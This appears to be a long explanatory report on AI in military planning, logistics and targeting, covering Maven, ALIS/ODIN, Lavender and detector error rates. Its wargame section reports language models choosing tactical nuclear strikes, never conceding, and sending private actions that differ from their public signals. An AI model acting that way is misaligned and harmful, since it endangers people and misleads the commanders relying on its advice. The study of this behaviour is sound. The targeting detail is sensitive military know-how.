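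In MASH, one tool's output became the next tool's input, as it would in a headquarters, and errors can build up in such a chain. In another illustrative case, if three tools were each right 90 percent of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right only about 73 percent of the time. The speed figure comes from a single captain, who compared the team's work with its own a week earlier, so practice may account for some of the gain. In July 2026, Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis was still under way and that early trends matched the previous successes (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*). Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, describes that month's DASH as more realistic than earlier ones, with geography, logistics and rules of engagement that changed during the simulation. Results from those conditions would be more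 useful to a commander than another demonstration of speed.

### Language models in simulated crises

If a language model plays the enemy in a staff's wargame or helps write a plan during a crisis, it matters whether the model tends to escalate. Researchers have studied this tendency by having models play national leaders in fictional conflicts.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, reviews two studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same US-China crisis, and the models were significantly more aggressive. The models' choices also depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario. Payne criticises such studies for typically using single decisions or very simple games, which leave no room for reputation or learning.

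In Payne's own experiment, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers, totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Both sides moved at once. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models received them as descriptions without numbers. Occasionally an "accident" replaced a model's choice with a more severe one, and only that model was told it was an accident.

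Claude used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. Each percentage is based on only 14 plays, counting both sides when a model played itself. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated its already extreme choices. No model picked any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. Payne suggests that training may make models reluctant to concede, or that they treat every concession as ruinous to their reputation. The game's design may also have contributed, since every match ended with a winner and a loser.

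Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behaviour. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, because different scenarios had different deadlines. Someone who had watched only the open-ended games would have called GPT-5.2 cautious, and the other models made that mistake. In one game Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's false alarms "may mask the actual transition to a strategic strike", but then predicted only a threat. The game ended in an all-out strike on that same turn.

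A commander can't use these results to estimate how often a planning tool would recommend something reckless. The models played heads of state, chose from a fixed list of moves and had no staff or superior to reject a move. People also take risks in games that they wouldn't take in life, and models that learned from human writing may do the same. Newer models have replaced all three. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of testing to proliferation and arms control.

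What the games can reveal is how far a model's advice depends on its circumstances. Staffs nearly always work to a deadline, so a force that tries out a planning tool only on unhurried problems may learn little about how it behaves in use. (Rules for such tests come later.)

### How to recognise a bad plan

An invented bridge, unit or missile range reads like a real one, so a reviewer can find it only by checking names and numbers against a record. Ohlund's team saw no invented details in DASH 3, where the tools worked from a defined set of documents, but Ohlund still warned about models not trained in military jargon and acronyms. Staffs in the field will usually work from messier material than the DASH 3 tools did.

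Tracing names doesn't catch every error. In the template that Goecks and Waytowich gave COA-GPT, a sample order for an aviation unit contains a command with an infantry unit's identification number. Both units exist in the template, so a search for invented units would miss the mistake. Nothing suggests that it affected the experiment, but in a real order it might go unnoticed until the infantry moved instead of the helicopters.

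Plans can also break physical or supply limits, for example by relying on a weapon that can't see through cloud or a convoy that needs more fuel than it carries. Often nobody notices these errors until the unit carrying out the plan works through the details. Ordinary software can catch many of them earlier by recalculating distances, fuel and timings separately from the model that wrote the plan, but only if somebody has entered the weather and the current supply figures. Claude blamed the two-week schedule for the lack of such checks in DASH 2, and said that developers of a real system would need longer.

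A third fault is that a model may present one plan as several different options. This is harder to spot because each option may be sound. For example, three options called Hammer, Swift Crossing and Northern Shield might all send the main force over the same bridge at dawn. COA-GPT's instructions required options to differ significantly, but again left the model to explain how they did. A reviewer can remove the names and summaries and compare only which units go where, when and in what order. The reviewer can also ask what single event would defeat each plan. If losing the bridge would defeat all three, the staff needs another option.

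COA-GPT had to give every unit a command, and an order that detailed leaves subordinates little freedom to adapt when the plan breaks down.

A model may also recommend a different plan when someone rewords the question. The 2024 finding about framing and GPT-5.2's response to deadlines both suggest this risk, although neither isolates it, because a new frame or a deadline can change the situation as well as the wording. A staff can easily check for it by having two officers give the model the same facts, with one asking which plan best protects a bridge and the other asking which plan is least likely to lose it. If the answers differ, the staff should find out why before showing either to the commander.

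## Supplying units and maintaining equipment

A plan that passes every check on paper can still fail because the guns run out of shells or the aircraft can't take off. Supply and maintenance staffs try to prevent this by recording what every unit holds and the condition of its equipment. Software can collect those records faster and predict shortages from them, but any errors in the records carry over into the predictions.

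### The four steps of ammunition resupply

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose extending Maven to all four steps of ammunition resupply: the forecast, the stock report, the order and the distribution plan. The Army is developing some of the pieces, but the complete system is only a proposal.

Maven already lists the planned targets, including those that analysts are still working on, and every unit with access sees the list in real time. Software could use the list to forecast how many rounds units will need, and update the forecast whenever the list changes. The forecast would leave out targets that nobody has planned, and a surprise attack may require more ammunition than all the planned targets combined.

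In the stock report, each unit lists what it holds, how fast it is using it, and what it expects to need over the next one to three days. These reports are often incomplete, probably partly because units tend to treat the figures as local administrative records, although planners elsewhere need them for combat planning. Combat probably makes the gaps worse, because the batteries firing most have the least time to count shells. The Army Software Factory is building a digital reporting tool, LOG TAK. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose connecting it to Maven so that planners could compare each unit's stock with its coming fire missions. Digital reporting reduces retyping and delay, but someone still has to count the stock correctly.

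Staff now write the order by checking the incoming figures, finding out what each supply point has available and drafting the document by hand. If Maven tracked depots and trucks as closely as it tracks guns, it could keep a draft order up to date for a commander to review and send. This would save a lot of work, but staff who build an order line by line know which figures they doubted. A commander reviewing a finished draft would need the software to mark those figures.

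The distribution plan assigns loads to trucks and routes, and it needs agreement from the supply points, the receiving units and the commanders whose areas the trucks will cross. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want a live map that shows which roads are passable, where obstacles block them and where a convoy would be exposed. With that map, software like a parcel company's could produce a delivery plan in minutes, and staff could use the time saved to respond faster or examine the alternatives more closely. Parcel companies don't drive off-road or under attack, so the Army can use their mathematical methods but has to supply its own data on the danger.

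### How much faster reporting helps

In a hypothetical example, an artillery unit holds 300 rounds and expects to fire 100 a day, so it has three days' supply. Deliveries arrive 36 hours after they are ordered, which leaves a comfortable margin. Then the enemy attacks, and the unit starts firing 250 rounds a day. At that rate it runs out after 28.8 hours.

| | Daily report | Automatic alert |
|---|---|---|
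| Staff learn of the change and order more | Hour 24 | Hour 1 |
| New rounds arrive | Hour 60 | Hour 37 |
| Time with no ammunition | 31.2 hours | 8.2 hours |
| Extra rounds needed at the start to avoid the gap | 325 | 86 |
| Highest daily rate of fire that would make the remaining rounds last | 33 | 193 |

The alert shortens the gap by 23 hours, but the rounds still arrive too late. To keep firing at the full rate, the unit needs 86 more rounds in reserve or an order sent at least 7.2 hours before the heavy firing starts. Staff can't order that early if the enemy decides when the heavy firing starts, but they can if it is part of their own plan, which is a good reason to connect the forecast to the target list.

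The alert also lets the commander choose to slow the guns early. In the first hour, cutting their fire to 193 rounds a day would make the stock last until the trucks arrive. By hour 24, only 50 rounds are left, and they would have to last another day and a half.

Expecting an alert after one hour is optimistic. By then the unit has fired about ten rounds instead of the forecast four, and a single fire mission could account for the extra six. Software that raises an alert over six rounds will raise many false ones, and staff will learn to ignore them. By hour 6 the difference is much clearer, at about 63 rounds against an expected 25, but if the alert waits until then, the delivery arrives at hour 42.

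### Predicting when parts will fail

Predictive maintenance uses sensor readings and past records to estimate when a part will fail, so that mechanics can replace it shortly beforehand. The older methods are to replace parts on a fixed schedule, which throws away good ones, or to wait until they break. A sensor on a helicopter might record the vibration of a gearbox. Software compares the pattern with those of gearboxes that later failed and estimates how many flying hours remain. A maintenance officer then decides whether to order a new gearbox and when to take the helicopter out of service.

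The Pentagon issued an interim policy on predictive maintenance in 2002. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022) found that the services were running trials but didn't regularly replace parts based on forecasts. Army and Navy officials cited cases where predictive maintenance may have prevented accidents with Apache helicopters and F/A-18 fighters, but acknowledged that their experience was limited. The services generally had no measures for judging the results.

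Ordering rules were one obstacle to using even accurate predictions. The services were only beginning to let units order a part before the old one broke. Under the earlier practice, a mechanic could receive a correct warning that a part would fail and have no replacement to fit.

It is also hard to measure how accurate the warnings are. If mechanics replace a part every time the software warns them, the part never fails in use, so nobody learns whether the warning was right unless someone dismantles the old part and records how worn it was. Forecasts that were accurate in peacetime may also be less reliable in war, when aircraft fly more often, carry heavier loads and sit in dust, because these conditions differ from those in the data the software was built on.

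As of January 2026, seven of GAO's 16 recommendations were still open, and six of those concerned measuring or monitoring results. The Navy had adopted measures such as maintenance hours per flight hour. The Army said it might choose its own measures in 2027.

Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, testified to the Senate that an AI tool had saved aircraft in the 2026 war with Iran, which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*). The tool, which isn't used for maintenance, takes top secret intelligence that crews need to avoid Iranian threats, converts it to a lower classification and sends it to cockpits and drone control stations. Conley said this takes two or three seconds, while people needed 20 to 30 minutes.

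A crew flying towards a missile launcher would benefit from hearing about it 20 minutes sooner. Conley referred to data showing that the tool had saved "a lot of aircraft" in 60 days, but the article gives no number. To produce one, analysts would have to work out which crews would otherwise have flown into range and been hit. Conley also described the people involved as "on the loop", and nobody can read and check a message in two seconds. If the software removed a detail the crew needed, or left in one it should have removed, people would probably find out only afterwards.

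### ALIS and the F-35

For more than a decade, US auditors have followed the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), an automated system that Lockheed Martin developed for the F-35 fighter. Squadrons use it to track parts, order spares, manage repairs, train and plan missions. After a flight, staff load the aircraft's data into a squadron server. The data then pass through a national server to a single central server owned by Lockheed.

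Certain F-35 parts have an electronic record of their history and remaining life. Under F-35 policy, an aircraft can fly only when ALIS holds the record for every such part. The rule makes sense because a part near the end of its life can look new, but a missing record can ground an aircraft even when nothing is wrong with the part.

Auditors visited five US sites for GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020). Users at all five said that electronic records for parts were frequently incorrect, corrupt or missing, so ALIS marked aircraft as unfit to fly when mechanics knew the parts were safe. One site had from zero to 400 problems with records in a week. Many of the problems began before the parts reached the squadrons. The Pentagon's inspector general found that 213 of the 263 spare parts delivered to one site in June 2018 had no electronic record.

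Squadrons worked around the problem. Leaders could decide to fly an aircraft despite the warning, and at one site they commonly did so even when it had more than 20 bad records. Staff also kept their own spreadsheets because they didn't always trust ALIS. Staff at one site estimated that this extra work took 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year, roughly the working time of three to five people. An Air Force site had 20 people tracking ALIS problems full time, although the Pentagon had intended the system to reduce the people and equipment the F-35 needs.

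Users told GAO that squadrons that keep ignoring false alerts might eventually ignore a real one. This is almost the reverse of automation bias, since people stop believing the software even when it is right. One commander generally made maintainers fix the data before a flight but would skip that step in wartime, when aircraft fly the most.

ALIS was also difficult to deploy. Its servers were carried in cases weighing about 200 pounds each and typically needed their own room aboard a ship. Internet connections at forward bases were slow or absent, and by December 2019 the Pentagon still hadn't determined how long an F-35 could safely fly without access to ALIS.

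Users said that ALIS had become faster over the previous five years, but its main problem was bad records, not speed or unsophisticated software. It applied a simple rule correctly to those records, and a more sophisticated model would have had to use the same ones.

### ALIS's successor in 2026

Since 2020, the Pentagon has been replacing ALIS with the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN). The F-35 Joint Program Office, which manages the aircraft for all the services, had installed the first 14 sets of new computers by January 2022. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to handle logistics and mission planning software for F-35* (2026) describes each set as two cases weighing about 140 pounds together, while an old server could weigh more than 800. The new computers also run the ALIS software about twice as fast as the old ones.

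Replacing the software has taken longer. In February 2026 the Navy announced a $47.6 million order for Lockheed to continue the move from ALIS to ODIN, with the work due to finish by December. GAO describes ALIS as already renamed in one progress note, but in another it expects the new name when the upgrade is complete.

DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, the Pentagon test office's review of the 2025 fiscal year, treats ALIS as still in use and describes a gap in its records. F-35 pilots sometimes have to reset unstable mission systems in flight. ALIS can't log these resets automatically, and pilots tend not to report them all, so the reliability figures omit many. A predictive model trained on those figures would overestimate the aircraft's reliability. The test office wants ODIN to record resets automatically.

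In April 2026 the Pentagon showed GAO a process for tracking ODIN's performance, including how quickly users can finish certain maintenance tasks and how the system affects fleet readiness. GAO had first recommended such a process for ALIS in 2014. Officials can now find out whether ODIN works better than ALIS.

GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that the share of time US F-35s could fly at least one of their missions fell from 67 percent in fiscal 2021 to 44 percent in 2025. ALIS explains at most part of this decline. The program office also blames a shortage of spare parts, slow repairs and corrosion, and the services accepted new aircraft that couldn't fly missions because their software was late. *Statement of Lieutenant General Gregory Masiello* (2026) adds that the support system was built for 700 to 800 aircraft and now serves more than 1,300.

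Several of the causes are failures of forecasting and record-keeping that software ought to help with. Planners underestimated how many spare parts the fleet would need. Maintainers waited for parts to run out instead of using data to predict the best time to order. The Pentagon also has no complete record of how many F-35 parts it has bought or where they all are, so it risks buying parts it already owns. But as with the artillery unit, knowing about a shortage sooner won't do much to supply the 48 parts for which a contractor's study found too little manufacturing capacity.

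A readiness figure needs a definition beside it. In the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing *To Receive an Update on the F-35 Aircraft Program* (2026), Senator Mark Kelly contrasted GAO's figure of 25 percent with the program office's 56 percent. Masiello replied that the higher figure counted aircraft able to fly at least one mission. GAO's figure counts only those able to fly all of their missions. A commander who saw either number on a screen labeled "ready" could badly misjudge how many aircraft were available for a particular job.

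### How supply software fails in fast operations

The failures below follow from how the software works, and the numbers are illustrative. All the failures get worse as fighting speeds up, because records go out of date sooner and staff have less time to question them.

A supply order can send trucks to a position that the unit has already left. Artillery often moves after firing to avoid return fire. If a battery moves every six hours and a delivery takes 36, the battery will have moved about six times by the time the trucks arrive. The drivers may be the first to notice, because an old symbol on a map looks like a new one unless the software shows its age. Staff can reduce the risk by sending trucks to a general area and confirming the meeting place shortly before the trucks arrive.

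Efficient plans can be fragile too. An optimiser set to minimise driving and idle vehicles will try to use every truck, so one breakdown delays several deliveries. The F-35 fleet shows the effect of having little to spare. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report*, Douglas Birkey of the Mitchell Institute, an aerospace research group, noted that the aircraft did well in the Iran war with priority for parts and attention, but that this puts stress on the rest of the fleet. Planners can require the optimiser to keep a minimum reserve. They can also test whether the plan still works without the busiest bridge.

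An optimiser may send every convoy down the same road, because the fastest road in the morning will probably still be the fastest in the afternoon. An enemy with a drone needs only a day or two to learn the pattern. Software that ranks roads by travel time alone will keep ranking this one highly until the first attack, and perhaps afterwards if the delay isn't recorded in its data. Planners can limit how often convoys use a road or have the software choose at random among several acceptable ones. Deliveries will then take longer on average, and unless someone accepts this in advance, a user in a hurry will switch the limit off.

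Stock figures can be wrong because a clerk mistyped them, a unit exaggerated its needs to be sure of getting enough, or an enemy altered them. Software can't distinguish these causes from the number alone, but it can compare the number with other records. If a battery started with 300 rounds, received none and fired 120, it should have 180. If it reports 80, someone should count the rounds. This check works only if the two records are separate, since an intruder who can change both can make them agree. The Pentagon's test office found further cyber weaknesses in the F-35 program in fiscal 2025, when testers completed only three of nine planned cyber tests. It wants the program to correct the weaknesses already found, and verify the fixes in ALIS, before moving that software to ODIN.

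The software may favour the units that report most often. A battery with working radios and a conscientious clerk sends a new figure every hour, and its shortage rises to the top of the resupply list. Another battery, under fire and jammed, last reported 200 rounds yesterday, so the list still shows 200. The software can correct for this by assuming that a silent unit keeps using ammunition, perhaps at the same rate as its neighbours, and raising its priority the longer it stays silent. A logistics officer should also check which units have received the most deliveries. If they are the ones that report most often and not the ones that fire most, the software is allocating ammunition by reporting frequency instead of need.

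## Finding and nominating targets

Targeting staffs work with data about an enemy who is hiding, whereas ammunition reports come from units that want the staff to know what they have. Most of what the targeting staffs' cameras and radars record isn't military. The staffs use these data to nominate targets to the board that validates them, and each nomination gives a location, the evidence and a reason for attacking. Software now does much of this work. US officials credit it with much of the speed of the 2026 war in Iran, but it is much harder to find out how often its suggestions are right.

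### From sensor data to a nomination

Suppose a drone films a rocket launcher under trees at the edge of a village. In a system such as Maven, the launcher goes through roughly five steps:

1. Detection: image recognition software labels a shape in the video as a launcher and draws a yellow box around it. It also gives a confidence score, which reflects how well the shape fits the examples the model learned from.
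2. Combining sources: the software puts the box on a map with other data about the same spot, such as a radar contact or an intercepted radio call.
3. Scoring: a model or an analyst uses all of these data to estimate how likely the object is to be a launcher.
4. Ranking: the software sorts the candidates by their importance to the commander, so that a launcher comes above a lorry.
5. Matching: the software lists the units that could strike the target and compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel.

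An analyst reviews the label and the evidence and decides whether to nominate the target. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes how a user can do all of this on one screen, then order the strike and watch the result. Combining data sources may save the most labour. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time assembling data and 3 percent analysing it. By 2024, US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources.

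Additional reports of a target strengthen the evidence when they come from independent sources. A radar contact and an intercepted call that both point to a launcher make a stronger case than either alone, because the two are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. But if one informant's report reaches the map through three databases, the analyst sees three symbols that all rest on one person's word. The analyst can discount the repeats only if the software shows where each item came from.

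A target can rank high on the list even when the evidence for it is weak. For example, if a possible missile launcher is 40 percent likely to be real and a fuel truck is 95 percent likely, sorting by importance still puts the launcher first. Matching targets to aircraft can make a doubtful target seem more certain, because it looks ready to strike when an aircraft is nearby. A staff can avoid this by showing the strength of the evidence in its own column and setting a minimum for nomination.

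Language models mostly support these steps and don't detect objects in the pictures. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven, said that the models can take in thousands of detections and find patterns over time. A model might pick out, for example, a truck that visits the same warehouse every night. An analyst still has to determine what the truck is carrying.

### Maven Smart System from Somalia to Iran

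Much of Maven's public history comes from *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. Several of the accounts below draw on it, so they don't independently confirm one another. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the book, describes the project's poor start. Special operations troops in Somalia received the first algorithms at the end of 2017, found them useless and disconnected them. The software later became more helpful, and in one live raid it spotted a person in the bushes whom every human screener had missed. Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong.

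Cukor wanted a digital map on which a user could click a dot, take its coordinates and target it. Palantir built the map, which became Maven Smart System. OODA Loop, a news and analysis site, quotes Bloomberg's description of a test at Fort Liberty in North Carolina in the summer of 2020. The software scanned satellite images and suggested a target, soldiers confirmed that it was a decommissioned tank, and a rocket launcher destroyed it. The test showed that the whole sequence could work, but an old tank on an Army base is about as easy to detect as any target.

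The claim that 20 people did the work of 2,000 comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the XVIII Airborne Corps used to develop Maven. Probasco (2024) reports in *Building the Tech Coalition* that the team of 20 matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The claim therefore compares exercises, some simulated and others with live fire at practice targets, with a real war.

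Army leaders hoped to go further and make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to strike and which to dismiss. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per target.

Maven's breakthrough came in 2022, when the corps began passing targets to Ukraine. The Americans called them "points of interest" to avoid appearing to join the war, and often sent an elevation, a time and a slightly imprecise location. According to Kraus, there were 70 on some days, and the record was 267. In February 2024, US forces used Maven to help find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, said people had checked the software's recommendations. NATO acquired its own version in 2025.

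The war in Iran began on 28 February 2026, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A Pentagon official quoted by Harper said that Maven had about 50,000 users in January, half the September total. Another official said that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how commanders could list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, the system could read the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

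CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but doesn't explain the calculation. Software can't have been the only reason. The number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles a force has, and some of the 1,000 targets were probably in the target database before the war. (Preliminary findings blame out-of-date maps for that day's strike on a school in Minab, and it is unclear whether AI played a part.)

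Language models reportedly raised the number of targets that Maven could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000. GZERO Media (2026) attributes these figures, which measure output and not accuracy, to Manson, who also warned that staff were losing the ability to cross-check at that speed. CSIS traces a similar fivefold gain in output to an anonymous official in Manson's book, so both reports may rest on the same estimate.

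Maven used Anthropic's Claude as its language model at the start of the war. The Pentagon has since barred the company from military work in a dispute over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and recruited others, including OpenAI, to replace it. A force that changes the model can't assume that test results from the old one apply to the new one.

### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's military has acknowledged using AI to help identify targets in Gaza. Public knowledge of how it used the software comes largely from anonymous officers who spoke to the magazine +972 and its partner Local Call. Nadibaidze and colleagues reviewed the military's statements and the officers' accounts in 2024 and could not independently verify either.

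In 2019 the chief of staff of Israel's military, Aviv Kochavi, created a division to produce targets faster. In 2022 Kochavi said it was identifying as many targets in a month as the military once had in a year. The military describes Gospel as software that extracts intelligence automatically and recommends targets to researchers. The military reported attacking 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, or about 430 a day.

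According to the anonymous officers, Gospel recommended buildings and Lavender marked people. Lavender reportedly used surveillance data on Gaza's 2.3 million inhabitants to score how likely each person was to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It was trained on data about known members to find people with similar characteristics. The officers said that intelligence staff checked samples of the resulting list for about two weeks, found them 90 percent accurate and stopped checking. After that, staff reportedly treated the list as an order and spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was male. One source said that staff working with Gospel were judged by how many targets they produced.

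The military replied in June 2024 that both systems are "merely tools" that help analysts compare existing intelligence, and that human analysts always identify the targets.

If the 90 percent figure is right, 100 of every 1,000 names on the list were wrong. The true share could be higher, since the staff could check the names only against other intelligence, which may also have had errors. The result also applies only to the list as it stood during the two weeks of sampling. Suppose Lavender's users first listed everyone who scored above 80 and later lowered the cutoff to 60. The people they added would resemble known members less closely, so a larger share would probably be civilians, such as a taxi driver who often phones fighters because they are customers. The staff would need to check new samples to detect any rise in the error rate.

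The military's reply and the officers' testimony differ mainly over how people used the software. Both could be partly true, since a military can design a tool as an index of intelligence and then, under pressure, use it as a list of people to attack. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an analyst who suggests something similar. The number of strikes doesn't show how the software was used, because 430 targets a day might be manageable for a large staff and far too many for a small one. An investigator would need to know how many people reviewed the names, how long they took and how many names they rejected.

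### Delta and Ukraine's other tools

Ukraine's defence ministry built Delta with NATO partners and adopted it in February 2023. It gives commanders a live map of the battlefield, which they combine with other intelligence to decide where to attack. In 2024, Nadibaidze and colleagues found it unclear how often Ukrainian forces used Delta and with what results.

Other Ukrainian tools speed up targeting without image recognition. With Kropyva, which a volunteer group developed in 2014, a scout types a target's coordinates into a tablet and the software sends them to the nearest artillery battery. By one report, 90 to 95 percent of Ukrainian gunners use it. GIS Arta shares targets in a similar way, and some experts regard it as ordinary software rather than AI. A person has usually found the target already, and the program saves time in passing it on. The typical error is therefore different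 too. If a scout mistypes a digit, the guns receive a precise location with nothing there, or the wrong thing, and better image recognition would not prevent that.

### How accurate the detectors are

The public figures for Maven are few and mostly old. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a report that Maven recognised people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy one week into the first combat trials in the Middle East. Results from Somalia at about the same time were far worse. Pentagon data published in 2024 put Maven's accuracy at about 60 percent, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad conditions, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent.

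"Accuracy" can mean the share of real targets that the software finds or the share of its labels that are correct. A detector can do well on one measure and badly on the other, and published accounts rarely specify which was used. Differences between published accuracy figures may therefore come partly from what the testers counted.

Some of the worst results came from using models in conditions that didn't match their training data. *Point, click, destroy*, a 2026 review of Manson's book, reports that models' success rate fell from 70 percent in Afghanistan to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. A human could see the people just as easily, but the models had apparently learned to rely on the background. In Ukraine, the algorithms struggled with snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off.

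According to *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), by the US technology and security think tank SCSP, image analysis software before Maven was also sensitive to weather, lighting and terrain, which convinced many analysts that only people could interpret complex scenes. Machine learning software can adapt if its developers get new examples. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes how US staff gathered satellite images of the tanks heading for Kyiv and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight. Soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises also noticed that changing weather had made an algorithm worse, and worked with its developers to improve it.

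These repairs needed people who noticed the problem, developers on call and new images. Training one algorithm can require 10,000 correctly labeled images. A force that moves to a new region may have none of these in the first days of a war, when it may also be striking the most targets.

The software has almost certainly improved, so the 60 percent figure is not a reliable description of Maven in 2026. In May 2024 the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produced Maven's image recognition models, said the models "meet or exceed" human performance. CSIS also reports dramatic improvement. Neither source gives measurements, and the official figures from the Iran war cover targets and users but not errors.

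Better figures may not exist. Kuntz (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence And War* that the Pentagon lacks tools to predict how accurate its algorithms will be. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, reports that the Pentagon has sharply cut its efforts to test major weapons and assess the risk to civilians.

A detector that is less accurate than an analyst can still be useful, because often nobody would otherwise look at the images. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. The Modern War Institute (2026) at West Point writes that algorithms can exceed people at identifying objects at scale, "but not necessarily in accuracy". They are therefore good at choosing which images an analyst should see, but there is a weaker case for letting them decide what the images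 show.

### Why most flags can be wrong

A detector's results depend heavily on how common targets are. Suppose a detector finds 90 percent of military objects and wrongly flags 5 percent of everything else. It examines 10,000 objects in open country, where 30 percent are military, and 10,000 in a city, where 1 percent are.

| | Open country | City |
|---|---|---|
| Military objects | 3,000 | 100 |
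| Found by the detector | 2,700 | 90 |
| Missed | 300 | 10 |
| Other objects | 7,000 | 9,900 |
| Wrongly flagged | 350 | 495 |
| All flags | 3,050 | 585 |
| Share of flags that are right | 89% | 15% |

The detector performs equally well in both places, but 85 percent of its flags in the city are wrong because there are far more civilian objects it can mistake for targets. An officer who learned to trust the software in open country, where about nine in ten flags were right, would have no reason to expect a different rate in the city until strikes went wrong.

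Finding more of the targets would barely help. If the detector found all 100 in the city, only 17 percent of its flags would be right. To match open country, where 89 percent of flags are right, it would have to wrongly flag only about 0.12 percent of other objects instead of 5 percent.

Users can reduce false alarms by requiring a higher confidence score before the software flags anything. With a stricter setting, the software might find only 60 percent of the city's targets but wrongly flag just 0.1 percent of other objects. It would produce about 70 flags, 86 percent of them correct, and miss 40 targets. The developer's default setting applies unless someone changes it, but commanders should choose the setting themselves because the choice weighs missed launchers against mistaken strikes.

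Another way is to flag only objects that two kinds of sensor both identify as targets. If a second sensor had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, both would flag 81 of the 100 targets and about 25 other objects, so 77 percent of the flags would be right. But two sensors often make the same mistakes. A bus with a long tube on its roof could look like a launcher in both camera and radar images.

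The same arithmetic helps explain why some officers would accept a weaker detector at sea. Manson was told that if civilian ships have had time to leave a declared war zone, most of what remains there belongs to the enemy. This assumes that every civilian crew heard the warning and was able to leave. Friendly ships would also still be at risk.

### Why cities are hard

The small number of targets causes only part of the problem. The detector is also less accurate in a city, so the illustration's figures of 90 percent and 5 percent are probably optimistic there.

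Buildings and bridges can block a drone's view of a vehicle. A drone may see a white pickup for three seconds before it drives under a bridge, and three white pickups may come out the other side. Tracking software can attach the label "rocket crew" to the wrong one and follow it to a family's house. An operator can see the failure in the track's history if the display marks the gap when the pickup was out of view, but not if it draws a smooth line across the gap.

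Many urban objects also have both civilian and military uses. A detector can correctly label a building as an apartment block but be unable to tell whether the basement holds a command post. Fighters may use a garage at night that mechanics use by day. Finding out how a building is being used takes other intelligence, and the use can change within hours, so a nomination for a dual-use building needs to give the time of each piece of evidence.

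An enemy will also try to fool the software. Camouflage lowers the share of real targets that it finds, and decoys (fake targets, such as a wooden or inflatable tank) lead it to flag false ones. Suppose the enemy in the illustrated city puts out 200 decoys, and the detector flags 90 percent of them. The flags rise from 585 to 765, and the share that are real military equipment falls from 15 to 12 percent. Combining sources can help, because a decoy that fools a camera may still lack a tank's engine heat or radio signals, but a careful enemy can add a heater and a transmitter. Wrecks cause a similar problem, because a detector retrained to recognise tanks without turrets will also flag tanks that have already been destroyed.

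Attacking decoys wastes ammunition and can hurt people nearby. It also inflates the count of destroyed targets, since a report of ten destroyed launchers may include seven wooden ones. If the staff then uses pictures of those strikes as training data, labelled as confirmed launchers, the next version of the software will be even more likely to mistake decoys for launchers.

Allied vehicles create a risk of friendly fire. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) gives the hypothetical case of an allied army operating a Soviet-designed T-72 tank. If every T-72 in the training data belonged to the enemy, the model may call this one hostile with 89 percent confidence. The score measures how closely the tank matches past examples, so it can be high even though the model was never trained to recognise a friendly T-72. The F-15 pilots in 1994 had a similar gap in their training, because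 none of their photographs showed a Black Hawk with extra fuel tanks. A gap in a model can affect more than the one aircraft a pilot flies, because every headquarters may be running the same model.

Adding pictures of allied vehicles helps only where they look different from the enemy's. When both sides use identical T-72s, telling them apart requires other information, such as a current feed of friendly positions, which allies have to agree to share.

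### How a failing detector shows

False alarms are fairly easy to count if analysts record every flag they reject and why. Staff can then compare the rejection rate by district, season and type of object. A sudden rise after snowfall or a move to a new city suggests that the software's training data don't match the new conditions. A rate near zero could mean that the software is excellent or that analysts aren't really checking its flags. One officer in Manson's book described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." The time analysts spend on each flag can help distinguish between these explanations.

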